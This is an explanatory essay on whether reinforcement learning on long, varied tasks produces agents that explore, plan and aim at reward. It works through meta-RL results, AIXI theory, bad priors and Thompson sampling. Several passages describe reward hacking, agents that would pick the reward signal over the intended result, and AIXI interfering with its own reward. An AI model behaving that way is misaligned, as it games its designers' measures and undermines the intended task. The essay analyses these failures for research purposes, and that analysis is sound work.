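# Whether long-horizon training on diverse tasks produces agents that explore and plan to maximise reward

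## What is being claimed

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning on long and varied enough tasks will produce AI systems that experiment, plan ahead and eventually aim at reward itself. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring rule turns the results into numbers called rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that actions that preceded high rewards become more likely. Developers have long used this method on games and robots, and they now use it to train language models on tasks that run for hours. The researchers' model of the end point is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 and that no real computer could run. Their argument combines several predictions, any of which could come true without the others.

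### Learning from reward

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) introduces its field with the example of a robot chef. In a variation on that example, a robot has to make soup in a kitchen it has never seen. At each step, the robot's sensors supply an observation. A policy, here a neural network, maps the robot's observations so far to its next action, such as opening a cabinet. The kitchen changes, a new observation arrives, and the loop repeats.

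Suppose the designers give a robot a reward of 10 for putting soup on the table and subtract 1 for every cabinet it opens. After twenty steps, the attempt ends and the kitchen resets. Those twenty steps are one episode, and training credits the reward earned in an episode to the actions taken in it. A robot that opens three cabinets, finds the pot and serves the soup gets a return, or total reward, of 7, while a robot that stands still gets 0.

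The horizon is the number of steps ahead that the return counts. Many training methods also discount: they multiply a reward that lies t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on up to the horizon. This can change which policy is best. With γ = 0.8, soup that is fifteen steps away counts for about 0.35 points, less than the price of opening one cabinet, and the robot does best to stand still. (People also use "horizon" for an agent's own looking ahead. A chess program that searches six moves deep has a planning horizon of six moves, whatever span its training counted.)

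The training algorithm needs the reward to adjust the network, but the designers can choose whether to also give it to the robot's policy as an input. After training, the network is no longer adjusted, and the robot keeps acting in kitchens where nobody may be computing the reward.

Reinforcement learning can be model-based or model-free. A model-based learner has a model that predicts what will follow from an action, and uses it to compare courses of action before taking one. A model-free learner has no such component, so training adjusts its policy, or its estimate of how much return each action brings, directly from experience. Kim and Lee (2026) observe in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that all the established optimal agents in the general theory of reinforcement learning are model-based, including AIXI. They present the first model-free agent with a proof that it comes close to optimal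 in the long run. In practice, developers commonly use model-free methods to train language models to reason. The term "model-free" describes only what the engineers built, and leaves open what the network may learn to compute.

### Language models and long tasks

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. Developers then typically train it to imitate worked examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning. *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) describes this stage as a warm-up for the reinforcement learning that follows. During reinforcement learning, the language model is the policy, and its actions are pieces of text, some of which are commands to tools such as a web browser or a computer terminal.

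Much of this training used to involve short tasks. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) notes that many of the best-known projects, including the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, used single-turn problems, where the model gets one question and gives one answer. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), most of what researchers had learned about training tool-using agents came from tasks of one step or a few turns, while real work takes dozens of tool calls.

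That is changing quickly. *T1* (2026) describes a 122-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with more than 300 rounds of tool calls. Each task consists of an instruction, an isolated computer environment and a verifier, which is a program hidden from the model that checks its work and produces the reward. *Tev* (2026) uses tasks that are varied as well as long, with 1,170 environments in seven domains. It also gives reward for partial progress at every step, because a single reward at the end of a long task provides little signal to learn from. A task can therefore run for hundreds of steps while much of the useful reward arrives soon after the action that earned it, so the number of steps alone is a poor guide to how much foresight training demands.

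Language models also complicate the evidence because they have trained on many descriptions of experiments, plans and incentives before they receive any reward. A habit that appears after reinforcement learning may therefore have been there already. The soup robot, by contrast, begins with random weights, so anything it does well, it learned from reward.

### Two kinds of exploration

During training the robot has to try things, or the algorithm will never learn that cabinets contain pots. The usual solution is to add variation from outside, for instance by making the robot take a random action now and then, or by giving it a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. This is training exploration, which Beck and colleagues call "meta-exploration" when the training covers many tasks.

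Learned exploration means actions that a trained policy takes to gain information it can use later. For example, the trained robot might be placed in a new kitchen, with its weights fixed and the random actions switched off. If it opens the cabinets along the wall, remembers where the pot was and later walks straight back to it, then the searching is part of what the policy learned. Erratic behaviour does not qualify, because the information has to affect what the robot does next.

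Yegon Kim makes the same distinction in the blog post *Emergent Exploration*, placing hand-designed exploration in the optimisation process and emergent exploration in the resulting policy. Kim adds that emergent exploration may depend on hand-designed exploration, because a model-free learner that never tries enough different actions may never reach the good policy in which exploration would have appeared. Adding randomness to training is therefore not evidence for or against the claim.

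### What counts as planning

Planning means choosing actions by representing and comparing their future consequences. Researchers have looked for it from the outside and from the inside.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues judged planning by its effects. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planning program almost perfectly, just because it does no explicit search. By their criteria, a planner should cope with new arrangements of a problem, learn from fairly little data and do better when it has more time to think. Their network met all three criteria, although it had no built-in planning machinery. *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, called this evidence "pretty weak" because it was only behavioural. A large stock of well-tuned rules of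 thumb might produce the same results.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applied the stricter standard to the same kind of network. It counts an agent as planning if the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. To test for this, the researchers first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the agent's future moves from the network's internal activity. They then watched these plans form and change as the network computed. Finally, they altered the plans inside the network to see whether the behaviour changed to match. The last step matters most because a network could contain a forecast of its own moves without using it to choose them.

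A language model can also plan in written reasoning. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) distinguishes computation within a policy from thinking that the policy selects as an action, such as writing out intermediate steps before answering. Written plans are much easier to read than internal activity, but they raise the same question of whether the plan guides the behaviour. If it does, changing the plan should change what the model does.

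### Three senses of "reward-maximising"

Textbooks commonly say that a reinforcement-learning agent's goal is to maximise reward. This is a harmless way to describe the training problem, but it can mean at least three things when applied to the trained agent.

The weakest is that the agent earns high reward. This is a fact about its scores.

A stronger claim is that the agent behaves as the best possible policy for its training tasks would. When the agent cannot know in advance which task it faces, the standard is the Bayes-optimal agent, the one with the highest expected return given its prior beliefs about which environment it is in. It opens cabinets to gain information exactly when doing so raises its expected return. Training across many tasks can approximate this agent. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a network with memory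 that, if training reaches its optimum, mimics the Bayes-optimal policy with no further change to its weights. That condition is hard to meet, and even meeting it would establish only how the agent acts on tasks like those it trained on.

In its strongest sense, the claim is that the agent aims at the reward signal itself. A reward-seeker, as defined here, would choose the reward if it had to choose between that and the intended result.

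The second sense does not imply the third. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes this clearest by distinguishing what a system is optimised *for* from what, if anything, it optimises. A bottle cap is optimised to keep water in the bottle, but it does not optimise anything itself. A trained network may be like the cap, or it may run its own search towards some objective, in which case the objective is whichever one happened to produce good results in training. The paper gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to head for doors or for red things, and only a maze with blue doors will show which it has learned.

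One version of the soup robot aims to get soup on the table, another to get a full bowl on the table, and a third to get a high number in the scoring system. In the training kitchens, all three open the same cabinets and earn the same 7 points. They behave differently only when somebody leaves the scoring system within their reach or switches it off.

Reward hacking, which means scoring well by a route the designers did not intend, does not by itself show that an agent plans to maximise reward. Suppose the camera that checks for soup also registers an empty bowl as soup, and the robot learns to serve empty bowls. The robot has hacked its reward, but it may have learned only to put bowls on tables. A low score does not rule out reward-seeking either, because an agent could seek reward clumsily.

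### The claim in three steps

With these distinctions in hand, the claim comes apart as follows.

1. Exploration emerges. Training on long, varied tasks yields a policy that acts in order to gain information it can use later.
2. Planning emerges. The policy comes to choose its actions by representing and comparing their future consequences.
3. Reward becomes the target. The agent turns these abilities to obtaining reward as such, even where that departs from the result its designers wanted.

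Strong evidence for the first step would be a policy with fixed weights and no added randomness that gives up reward early in an unfamiliar task, learns something as a result, and earns more later. The policy should also stop exploring when too little time remains to benefit from what it would learn. It would count against the step if policies with memory, after long and varied training that had clearly succeeded in other ways, still failed to gather information worth more than the reward they would give up to get it.

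Skilled play on new problems is some evidence for the second step, and an internal plan that steers behaviour is much stronger evidence. The step would be less plausible if an agent's skill collapsed when familiar pieces appeared in new combinations, or if the agent gained nothing from extra computation. If researchers could rewrite an apparent plan without changing the agent's actions, that plan would not be evidence for the step, though the agent might still be planning elsewhere in the network.

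Training scores cannot settle the third step, because every candidate aim that survives training earns a good score there. The relevant evidence comes from choices where the agent can tell that pursuing reward and pursuing the intended result require different actions. Repeatedly choosing reward, in different settings and when it comes from a new source, is evidence for the step, while choosing the intended result or sticking to a habit such as serving bowls is evidence against it. Researchers disagree about whether there is any general reason to expect agents to choose reward.

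The steps are logically independent. A robot can search cabinets by a simple learned routine without planning, and a robot that plans well may be planning to make soup rather than to maximise reward. People who defend one step do not always defend the rest. In *Emergent Exploration*, Kim argues for the first step, calls the conditions for useful learned reasoning a big open question, and does not discuss the third.

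### Where the argument comes from

The claim's oldest source is the theory of ideal agents. One such agent, AIXI, explores without a curiosity bonus or random moves, because the information is worth having over a long enough future. From 2016 onward, work on meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) suggested that ordinary networks could learn to do something similar. Meta-RL uses reinforcement learning over many tasks to produce a policy that can learn within a new task without changing its weights. The claim's two conditions, a long horizon and varied tasks, come from this work. A long horizon gives early discoveries time to increase later reward by enough to justify the exploration, and Beck and colleagues note that the longer the scored period, the more exploration is optimal. Varied tasks prevent the policy from memorising one sequence of actions, so it has to find out which task it is in.

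Hubinger and colleagues added an argument about planning, or more exactly about search. Tic-tac-toe needs no search, because a few simple rules give perfect play. But suppose an environment comes in N versions and each calls for a completely different policy. Training has a budget P of "optimisation power". It can spend part of the budget, f(x), on building a search procedure that contributes x in whichever version the agent meets, and must spread the rest over all N versions. Each version then receives

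(P − f(x)) / N + x.

As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not. As an invented example, suppose building a search procedure of strength x used x² of the budget. The best choice would then be x = 1 for two versions and x = 5 for ten, if the budget allowed it. Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model with questionable assumptions, and they list pressures in the other direction. Training by small adjustments may never reach a working search procedure if a partly built one is useless, and a penalty on computing time favours ready-made rules.

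Conjecture later tied this argument to meta-RL, reasoning that most reinforcement learning meets the conditions for meta-RL by default. Even a single maze is a set of tasks if the agent starts from a different square each time. The essay was more cautious about whether this produces planning. A policy that approximates the Bayes-optimal one must in effect account for what would be best in each world the agent might be in, which resembles planning, but a network might learn shortcuts that give the same answer without working through the possibilities. Neither argument establishes what a learned search would be searching for.

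## AIXI, an ideal agent that explores because it maximises reward

AIXI is a rule for choosing actions, for an agent with unlimited computing power and almost no prior knowledge of its world. How much the agent explores depends heavily on how far ahead it looks and on its initial beliefs.

### Building the agent

At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. The history is the record of actions and percepts so far. Unlike the soup robot, AIXI always sees its reward. Its world also never resets, so an early mistake can be permanent.

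An environment is a rule that takes the history and the latest action and gives the next percept, or the probability of each possible percept. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an odd example, an environment that shows the agent nothing and gives a reward of 1 only when its latest action is the word "prime" or "composite", whichever correctly describes the current step number. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this class of environments probably includes the real world, because current theories of physics are computable.

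AIXI starts by giving each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. This is a numerical form of Occam's razor, since shorter programs describe simpler worlds. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the weights depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

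As percepts arrive, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule. If only three programs are left, with lengths of 3, 4 and 4 bits, their weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, which correspond to probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The agent then opens a cabinet and finds no pot. The shortest program predicted a pot, so AIXI discards it, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 1/2 each. If an environment involves chance, an unlikely percept lowers the environment's weight without eliminating it.

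To choose an action, AIXI works backwards from a last step m. For every history that could have occurred by then, it finds the final action with the highest expected reward. One step earlier, it averages over the percepts that might arrive, already knowing what it would do after each one, and again picks the best action. It repeats this until it reaches the present step, k. In symbols, the action is

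aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{eₖ} max_{aₖ₊₁} Σ_{eₖ₊₁} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ),

where

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ_{q : q(a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The second line defines ξ, AIXI's mixture of all environments. It adds up the weights of every program q that outputs exactly the percepts e₁…eₘ when it receives the actions a₁…aₘ. The first k − 1 actions and percepts have already happened, so any program that contradicts them drops out of the sum. That takes care of the Bayesian updating. (Dividing by the total weight of the surviving programs would turn the weights into probabilities, but it would scale every option equally and leave the choice unchanged.)

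In the first line, rₖ + … + rₘ is the return from the current step to the last. Each Σ sums over the possible percepts at one step, and each max selects the best action given everything the agent would have seen by that point. The argmax at the front returns the best action rather than its value. Discounted versions multiply each reward by a discount factor.

AIXI explores because max and Σ alternate in its equation, so later choices can depend on what earlier actions revealed. If AIXI had to fix all its actions in advance, every max would stand to the left of every Σ. Looking inside a cabinet would then have no value as information, because nothing the agent saw could change what it did next.

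AIXI plans and seeks reward by definition, because its formula compares possible futures and adds up only their reward, including any the agent gets by interfering with the reward signal. AIXI therefore cannot show that training would produce planning or a desire for reward, but it does show that an agent with both will explore under some conditions.

### A two-state example

*Emergent Exploration* illustrates those conditions with a world that has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A and can stay or move at each step. The reward in A is always 0. The reward in B is either always +1 or always −1, and the agent does not know which. The agent receives B's reward when it enters B and on every further step it stays there. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to +1.

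With L steps left, the agent could move to B, see what it pays and then decide what to do. With probability p, B is good, and the agent stays for a total of L. With probability 1 − p, B is bad, so the agent loses 1, goes back to A and gets 0 from then on. The expected return of this plan is

pL − (1 − p).

Staying in A is worth 0. Kim's version sets p at 0.5, which makes visiting B worth 0.5(L − 1), so the agent should visit B whenever it has more than one step left.

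At p = 0.1, B is probably bad. Over 5 steps, trying B is worth 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so the agent stays in A. Over 50 steps, it is worth 5 − 0.9 = 4.1, so the agent tries B. The two options tie at 9 steps, and the agent explores if it has more. If p were 0.01, the agent would explore only if it had more than 99 steps.

Only the horizon differs between the 5-step and 50-step cases. The agent's beliefs are the same, and neither calculation includes an exploration bonus. Leike describes information-seeking agents that ignore reward and maximise how much they expect to learn. Such an agent would visit B in both cases, whereas AIXI does not visit B with 5 steps left because it expects to lose more reward by visiting than it would gain from what it learns.

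The plan also depends on the agent being able to react to the first reward. At p = 0.1 and L = 50, going to B and staying there whatever the first reward is has an expected return of −40, and going to B and coming straight back has an expected return of −0.8. No fixed sequence of moves beats staying in A, so the whole gain of 4.1 comes from choosing the second move after seeing the first reward.

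If the agent acts forever and discounts reward by γ per step, a good B is worth 1/(1 − γ) instead of L. At p = 0.1, the agent explores only if 1/(1 − γ) is above 9, so γ must be above about 0.89.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as solving the trade-off between exploration and exploitation implicitly, and the example shows how. For AIXI, p would be the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs in which B gives a reward of +1. AIXI would also have to consider more complicated possibilities, such as a B that gives −1 for a thousand steps and +1 afterwards. Its exploration can fall short when it faces possibilities of this kind.

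### When AIXI stops exploring

AIXI is Bayes-optimal under its own weighting of all computable environments. *From AGI to ASI* points out that this does not mean AIXI gets the highest possible reward in every environment. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter says one can regard AIXI as Bayes-optimal "by construction", and compares AIXI to John Gittins's solution of the bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts.

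A different standard asks whether the agent eventually does as well as possible in whichever environment it is actually in. Let V^π(h) be the value of following policy π after history h in the true environment, meaning the expected discounted reward from then on, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V*(h) be the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of the standard:

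- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V*(h) − V^π(h) shrinks to zero in every environment in the class.
- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over time shrinks to zero. The agent can then go on making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would meet the weak version. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI can permanently stop exploring. Leike gives a short proof, which can be illustrated with a lever and a corridor. Pulling the lever gives a reward of 0.5. Walking down the corridor gives no reward for a long time, and at step t the corridor is so long that any rewards beyond it make up at most 1/t of the agent's future value.

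Suppose AIXI kept going back to the corridor forever. The true value of its policy at the start of each walk would be at most 1/t, which shrinks towards zero. Bayesian agents learn to predict the value of the policy they are following, so AIXI's estimate of that value would also shrink towards zero. But AIXI never gives the true environment less than its initial weight w, and in that environment the lever always gives a reward of 0.5, so AIXI always values pulling the lever at w/2 or more. Because AIXI follows the policy it values most, its estimate for that policy can't fall below w/2. AIXI must therefore stop going back to the corridor after some step t₀.

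A second environment is identical until t₀, after which taking the corridor gives a reward of 1 on every step. AIXI has made the same observations in both environments, so it keeps pulling the lever and forgoes 0.5 reward per step forever. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, explains that the agent eventually judges the expected reward from further exploration too low to justify it.

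AIXI calculated correctly here, because a corridor that changes at exactly the wrong moment was improbable under its prior. But it may never learn the value of actions it has stopped taking, because it learns the value of actions by taking them. A longer horizon does not fix this in general, because the corridor in the proof lengthens with the horizon.

A growing horizon does help in simpler worlds. Leike cites Hutter's result for environments with a finite number of fully visible states, where the agent can always get from any state to any other. If the agent's prior covers only such environments and its horizon grows without limit, the Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. As the horizon grows, exploring the whole environment again takes up an ever smaller part of the future the agent cares about.

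### A prior that prevents exploration

AIXI can also fail from the first step. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow almost any policy its designer chooses, such as always pulling the left of two levers.

The construction starts from an ordinary mixture of environments, ξ, and adds an environment called ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν behaves exactly like ξ. The first time the agent does anything else, ν starts paying 0 and continues to do so forever. The new prior is

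ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. (The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows.) Every computable environment still has some weight through ξ, so the prior has not ruled anything out.

While the agent pulls the left lever, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no percept can favour one over the other. Their probabilities stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. If the agent pulled the right lever, it would get 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the expected value of doing so is at most

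ε/(1 + ε),

which is less than ε. AIXI will therefore keep pulling the left lever as long as it expects a value above ε from doing so.

With ε = 0.01, for example, AIXI values the right lever at no more than 0.0099. If it expects 0.02 from the left lever, it will never pull the right one, even if the right one always gives a reward of 1. A single pull would prove the belief false, but AIXI expects that pull to give less reward than the left lever. Leike and Hutter give a similar example with prediction. If π gets every third bit of a sequence right, AIXI will also be right only a third of the time, which is worse than guessing at random.

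The effect of the horizon also depends on whether the agent thinks it can recover from mistakes. Suppose the agent in the two-state example could never leave B if B turned out to be bad. Trying B would then be worth pL − (1 − p)L. At p = 0.1 that is −4 over 5 steps and −40 over 50, so a longer horizon makes exploring less attractive. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction when its horizon is one step, because an agent that short-sighted is too "hedonistic" for the threat to deter it.

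One could object that nobody would choose such a prior, and Leike and Hutter agree that the universal Turing machine behind it is unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. The bad machine is also quite close to an ordinary one by one measure, because it can run any program written for the ordinary machine with about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is about 7 bits when ε = 0.01.

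The choice of universal Turing machine matters much less for pure prediction. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, so changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and Leike and Hutter show that AIXI cannot have a comparable guarantee.

This also weakens the case for treating AIXI as the standard of intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* presents AIXI as the upper bound of the Legg–Hutter score, which measures an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when a different machine sets the weights. Under some weightings, even an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, since which agent is best depends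 on the prior.

### Adding exploration

Thompson sampling is one remedy. The agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as if that environment were the real one. It picks again after about one effective horizon, the stretch of future that contains nearly all the discounted reward.

In the two-state example with p = 0.1 and a short horizon, AIXI never visits B. A Thompson sampler has a one-in-ten chance of visiting B each time it samples an environment, so its first visit comes, on average, at about the tenth sample, and one visit resolves its uncertainty about B. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, about one sample in a hundred comes from the original mixture ξ, so the agent eventually acts on environments in which pulling the right lever is not punished.

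Thompson sampling works because the agent's belief in the true environment never falls to zero, so it keeps picking that environment from time to time. If it picks an environment in which it expects too much reward, it discovers the error by acting on that expectation. It discovers that other environments led it to expect too little when it picks the true one and does better than they predicted. Leike proves that the expected gap between V* and the value of Thompson sampling shrinks to zero in every environment the agent considers possible. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also suggests Thompson sampling to ease AIXI's difficulties with bad priors.

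Thompson sampling has a lower expected return under the agent's own beliefs than the Bayes-optimal policy. Leike gives an example with n + 1 slot machines. The first always pays 1 − ε, one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With 100 unknown machines, 100 steps and ε = 0.01, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first machine and misses out on a total reward of 1. The Thompson sampler tries about 50 machines before it finds the best one, which is too late to benefit much from it, and misses out on about 50.

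Lattimore and Hutter add exploration more directly. At step k, their agent starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/k, and the burst lasts about log k steps. Otherwise, it acts as if it were in the first environment on its list that fits everything it has seen. They prove that this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal for deterministic environments when the discount factor is constant. The bursts have to get longer because some rewards appear only after a long run of unpromising actions, which isolated random actions would be unlikely to produce.

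Even this fails if the agent looks far enough ahead. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that weights the reward at step k by 1/(k(k + 1)). At step t, half of the total weight on future rewards lies beyond step 2t. To rule out a hidden reward of that size, the agent would have to explore from t to 2t, and do so repeatedly, which would take up a fixed share of its life. They prove that no deterministic policy can be even weakly asymptotically optimal with this discounting. For the more common constant discount, Kim and Lee show that Self-AIXI, a variant that predicts the value of its own actions, can get close to optimal in the long run by taking random actions at a fixed rate.

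Unlimited exploration can also be fatal. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must keep trying courses of action that look bad, because any of them might turn out to be better. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if the environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, eventually cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in their term, "incapacitated".

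This does not count as a failure under the definition of asymptotic optimality, which compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. In a trap with no way out, every policy does equally badly. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and defers to the mentor less as it learns. AIXI's reluctance to test everything looks like a sensible precaution if mistakes are permanent, though it looks like a defect if they are easy to recover from.

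### Why nobody can run it

Planning as AIXI does would be hopelessly slow even if the environment were known. With two possible actions and two possible percepts per step, there are 4^50 (about 10^30) possible futures over 50 steps.

A more basic obstacle is that AIXI is incomputable: no algorithm can carry it out, however long it runs. The formula needs the total weight of all programs that fit the history, but some programs run forever without producing the next percept, and no general method can identify all of them. Ties are a further problem, because it can be impossible to establish that two actions have exactly the same value. Leike shows that an agent can avoid this problem by accepting an action within ε of the best. A procedure can then keep revising its answer and eventually settle on such an action, but it gives no signal when it has settled.

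Part of the difficulty is that the agent must do well in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter show that no computable, deterministic agent can be even weakly asymptotically optimal in all of them. For any such agent, there is a computable environment that computes the agent's next action and gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The agent gets 0 forever, while a policy that always took a different action would get 1 on every step.

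Computable policies can still get arbitrarily close to AIXI's expected return. Leike and Hutter prove this with a lookup table that lists AIXI's action for every possible history up to step k. After step k, the policy can do anything, because discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible if k is large enough. During those k steps, the policy explores exactly as AIXI does, without planning or updating beliefs. The proof shows that such a table exists but gives no practical way to fill it in.

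## How training on many tasks can teach a policy to explore

Meta-RL is a practical way to approximate such a table for a limited family of tasks rather than every computable environment. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) each trained a network with memory on a long series of related tasks.

### A policy that is also a learning procedure

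Both groups used recurrent networks. A recurrent network has a hidden state, a set of numbers that serves as its memory. The hidden state changes at every step and resets when a new task begins, while the weights change slowly during training, over many thousands of tasks.

After training, the researchers freeze the weights. If the network still improves during a new task, the improvement must come from changes in its hidden state. The network is then running its own learning procedure, which Wang and colleagues stress can differ sharply from the algorithm that trained it. The soup robot's weights might reflect what most kitchens have in common, such as pots being in low cabinets, while its hidden state would record that the left cabinet in this kitchen is empty.

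Duan and colleagues gave their network several attempts at each task. At every step, the network received an observation, its own last action, the resulting reward and a flag showing whether the attempt had ended. Its hidden state carried over from one attempt to the next, and the return was the total reward from all of them. (Duan and colleagues call each attempt an episode and the series a trial, but the series is the episode in the sense defined earlier, because training credits reward across all of it.) A robot trained this way can lose points by opening cabinets on its first attempt and still earn more in total, because it serves the soup faster on the second. The designers add no reward for gathering information. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes the need to explore as implicit in maximising reward over several attempts.

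Duan and colleagues tested this in mazes that the agent saw through a simulated camera. They trained the agent on 1,000 small mazes, with two attempts at each, and tested it on 1,000 others. In the best training run, successful first attempts took 52 steps on average, and successful second attempts took 39. The agent usually remembered where the target was, but sometimes it forgot and searched the maze again.

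Wang and colleagues started with a simpler task: dividing 100 pulls between two slot machines with unknown odds. After 20,000 training episodes and with its weights frozen, the network lost less reward than Thompson sampling but more than Gittins's optimal method. Thompson sampling draws a possible environment at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were the real one. These results average the best five of 100 training configurations, so they don't show how well the method usually performs.

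### Does ordinary training meet the conditions?

Conjecture lists four ingredients for meta-RL:

1. The agent's observations correlate with reward.
2. Its observations correlate with its past actions.
3. It has a memory that lasts from step to step.
4. It trains on a distribution of tasks.

The first two let the agent work out which of its actions led towards reward, the third lets it use that information later, and the fourth makes the effort worthwhile.

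Conjecture's claim that ordinary training has all four by default is fair for the first three. An agent need not receive the reward as a number if it can see things that correlate with reward, such as soup on the table. With slot machines there is nothing else to see, and Wang and colleagues' network did no better than chance without the reward input. Memory is also common, since recurrent networks have a hidden state and language models have the text in their context. Conjecture adds that a network without memory can sometimes store information in its surroundings. For example, a robot could leave open every cabinet it has checked.

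The fourth ingredient is harder to assume. In Conjecture's example of a maze with varying starting squares, an agent that can see which square it is on has nothing to find out, because the best move from each square never changes. Exploration helps only if the tasks differ in some way that the agent cannot see at first, can discover by acting, and needs to know to act well. For example, a robot needs to explore an unfamiliar kitchen, but not one it already knows well, even if it starts in a random spot.

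The list also leaves out the horizon. If the hidden state resets after each attempt and the return counts only that attempt's rewards, the robot gains nothing by learning about the kitchen for the next attempt.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) do give Conjecture's position some support in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. They show that meta-learning can arise from a single unbroken stream of data. An agent with finitely many memory states must return to at least one of them repeatedly. Each return works like the start of a new task, and the hidden state of the process generating the data determines which task it is. Their argument covers prediction, and they warn that designers cannot easily control what a system learns this way.

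### The training tasks become the prior

Suppose that in 1,000 training kitchens the pot is in the left cabinet 600 times, in the right cabinet 300 times and in a drawer 100 times. The robot opens the left cabinet and finds it empty. That leaves 400 kitchens, and in 300 of them the pot is in the right cabinet. Among the training episodes that reach this point, opening the right cabinet succeeds 75% of the time and opening the drawer 25%. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities, although neither the robot nor the training algorithm has calculated them.

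The general argument works the same way. Let θ stand for everything about a task that the agent cannot see at the start, and let P(θ) be the share of training episodes that use that task. The policy π sees only the history h, and training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) · E[return | θ, π].

The probability that an episode has task θ and history h is the product of three factors: P(θ), the probability that the policy chose the actions in h, and the probability of the percepts in h given θ and those actions. Because the policy cannot see θ, the middle factor is the same for every task, and it cancels when one task is compared with another. This leaves

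P(θ | h) = P(θ) · P(percepts in h | θ, actions in h) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all tasks. This is Bayes' rule with the training distribution as the prior. At every history, the best policy takes the action with the highest expected return when the tasks are mixed in these proportions, and that is the definition of the Bayes-optimal agent. Ortega and colleagues describe the training data as "implicitly filtered" by Bayes' rule.

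The argument identifies the best policy but doesn't show that training will find it. It also assumes the agent is trained to maximise expected return. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that a Bayes-optimal agent is indifferent to risk and treats a bet with unknown odds like one with known odds. The researchers changed the training procedure and got agents that were sensitive to both risk and unknown odds.

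### Copying the best action or maximising return

Ortega and colleagues are often cited for a formula that averages over the hidden task parameters:

π(a | h) = ∫ P(a | θ, h) P(θ | h) dθ.

Here P(a | θ, h) is the probability that an expert who knew the task would take action a, and P(θ | h) is the probability of the task given the history. The agent's own past actions do not count as evidence about θ, since it chose them without knowing θ. (Ortega and colleagues write a sum, and note that it extends to continuous parameters.)

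Conjecture presents this integral as the target that meta-RL agents learn to approximate, and uses it as part of its case for learned planning. Ortega and colleagues' report, however, applies the formula to a different kind of training, in which an expert who knows the task supplies the best action at each step and the network learns to predict the expert's actions. The result is a Thompson sampler. The agents of Duan and of Wang have no expert to copy and learn from return alone, a case that Ortega and colleagues treat separately and call far more challenging.

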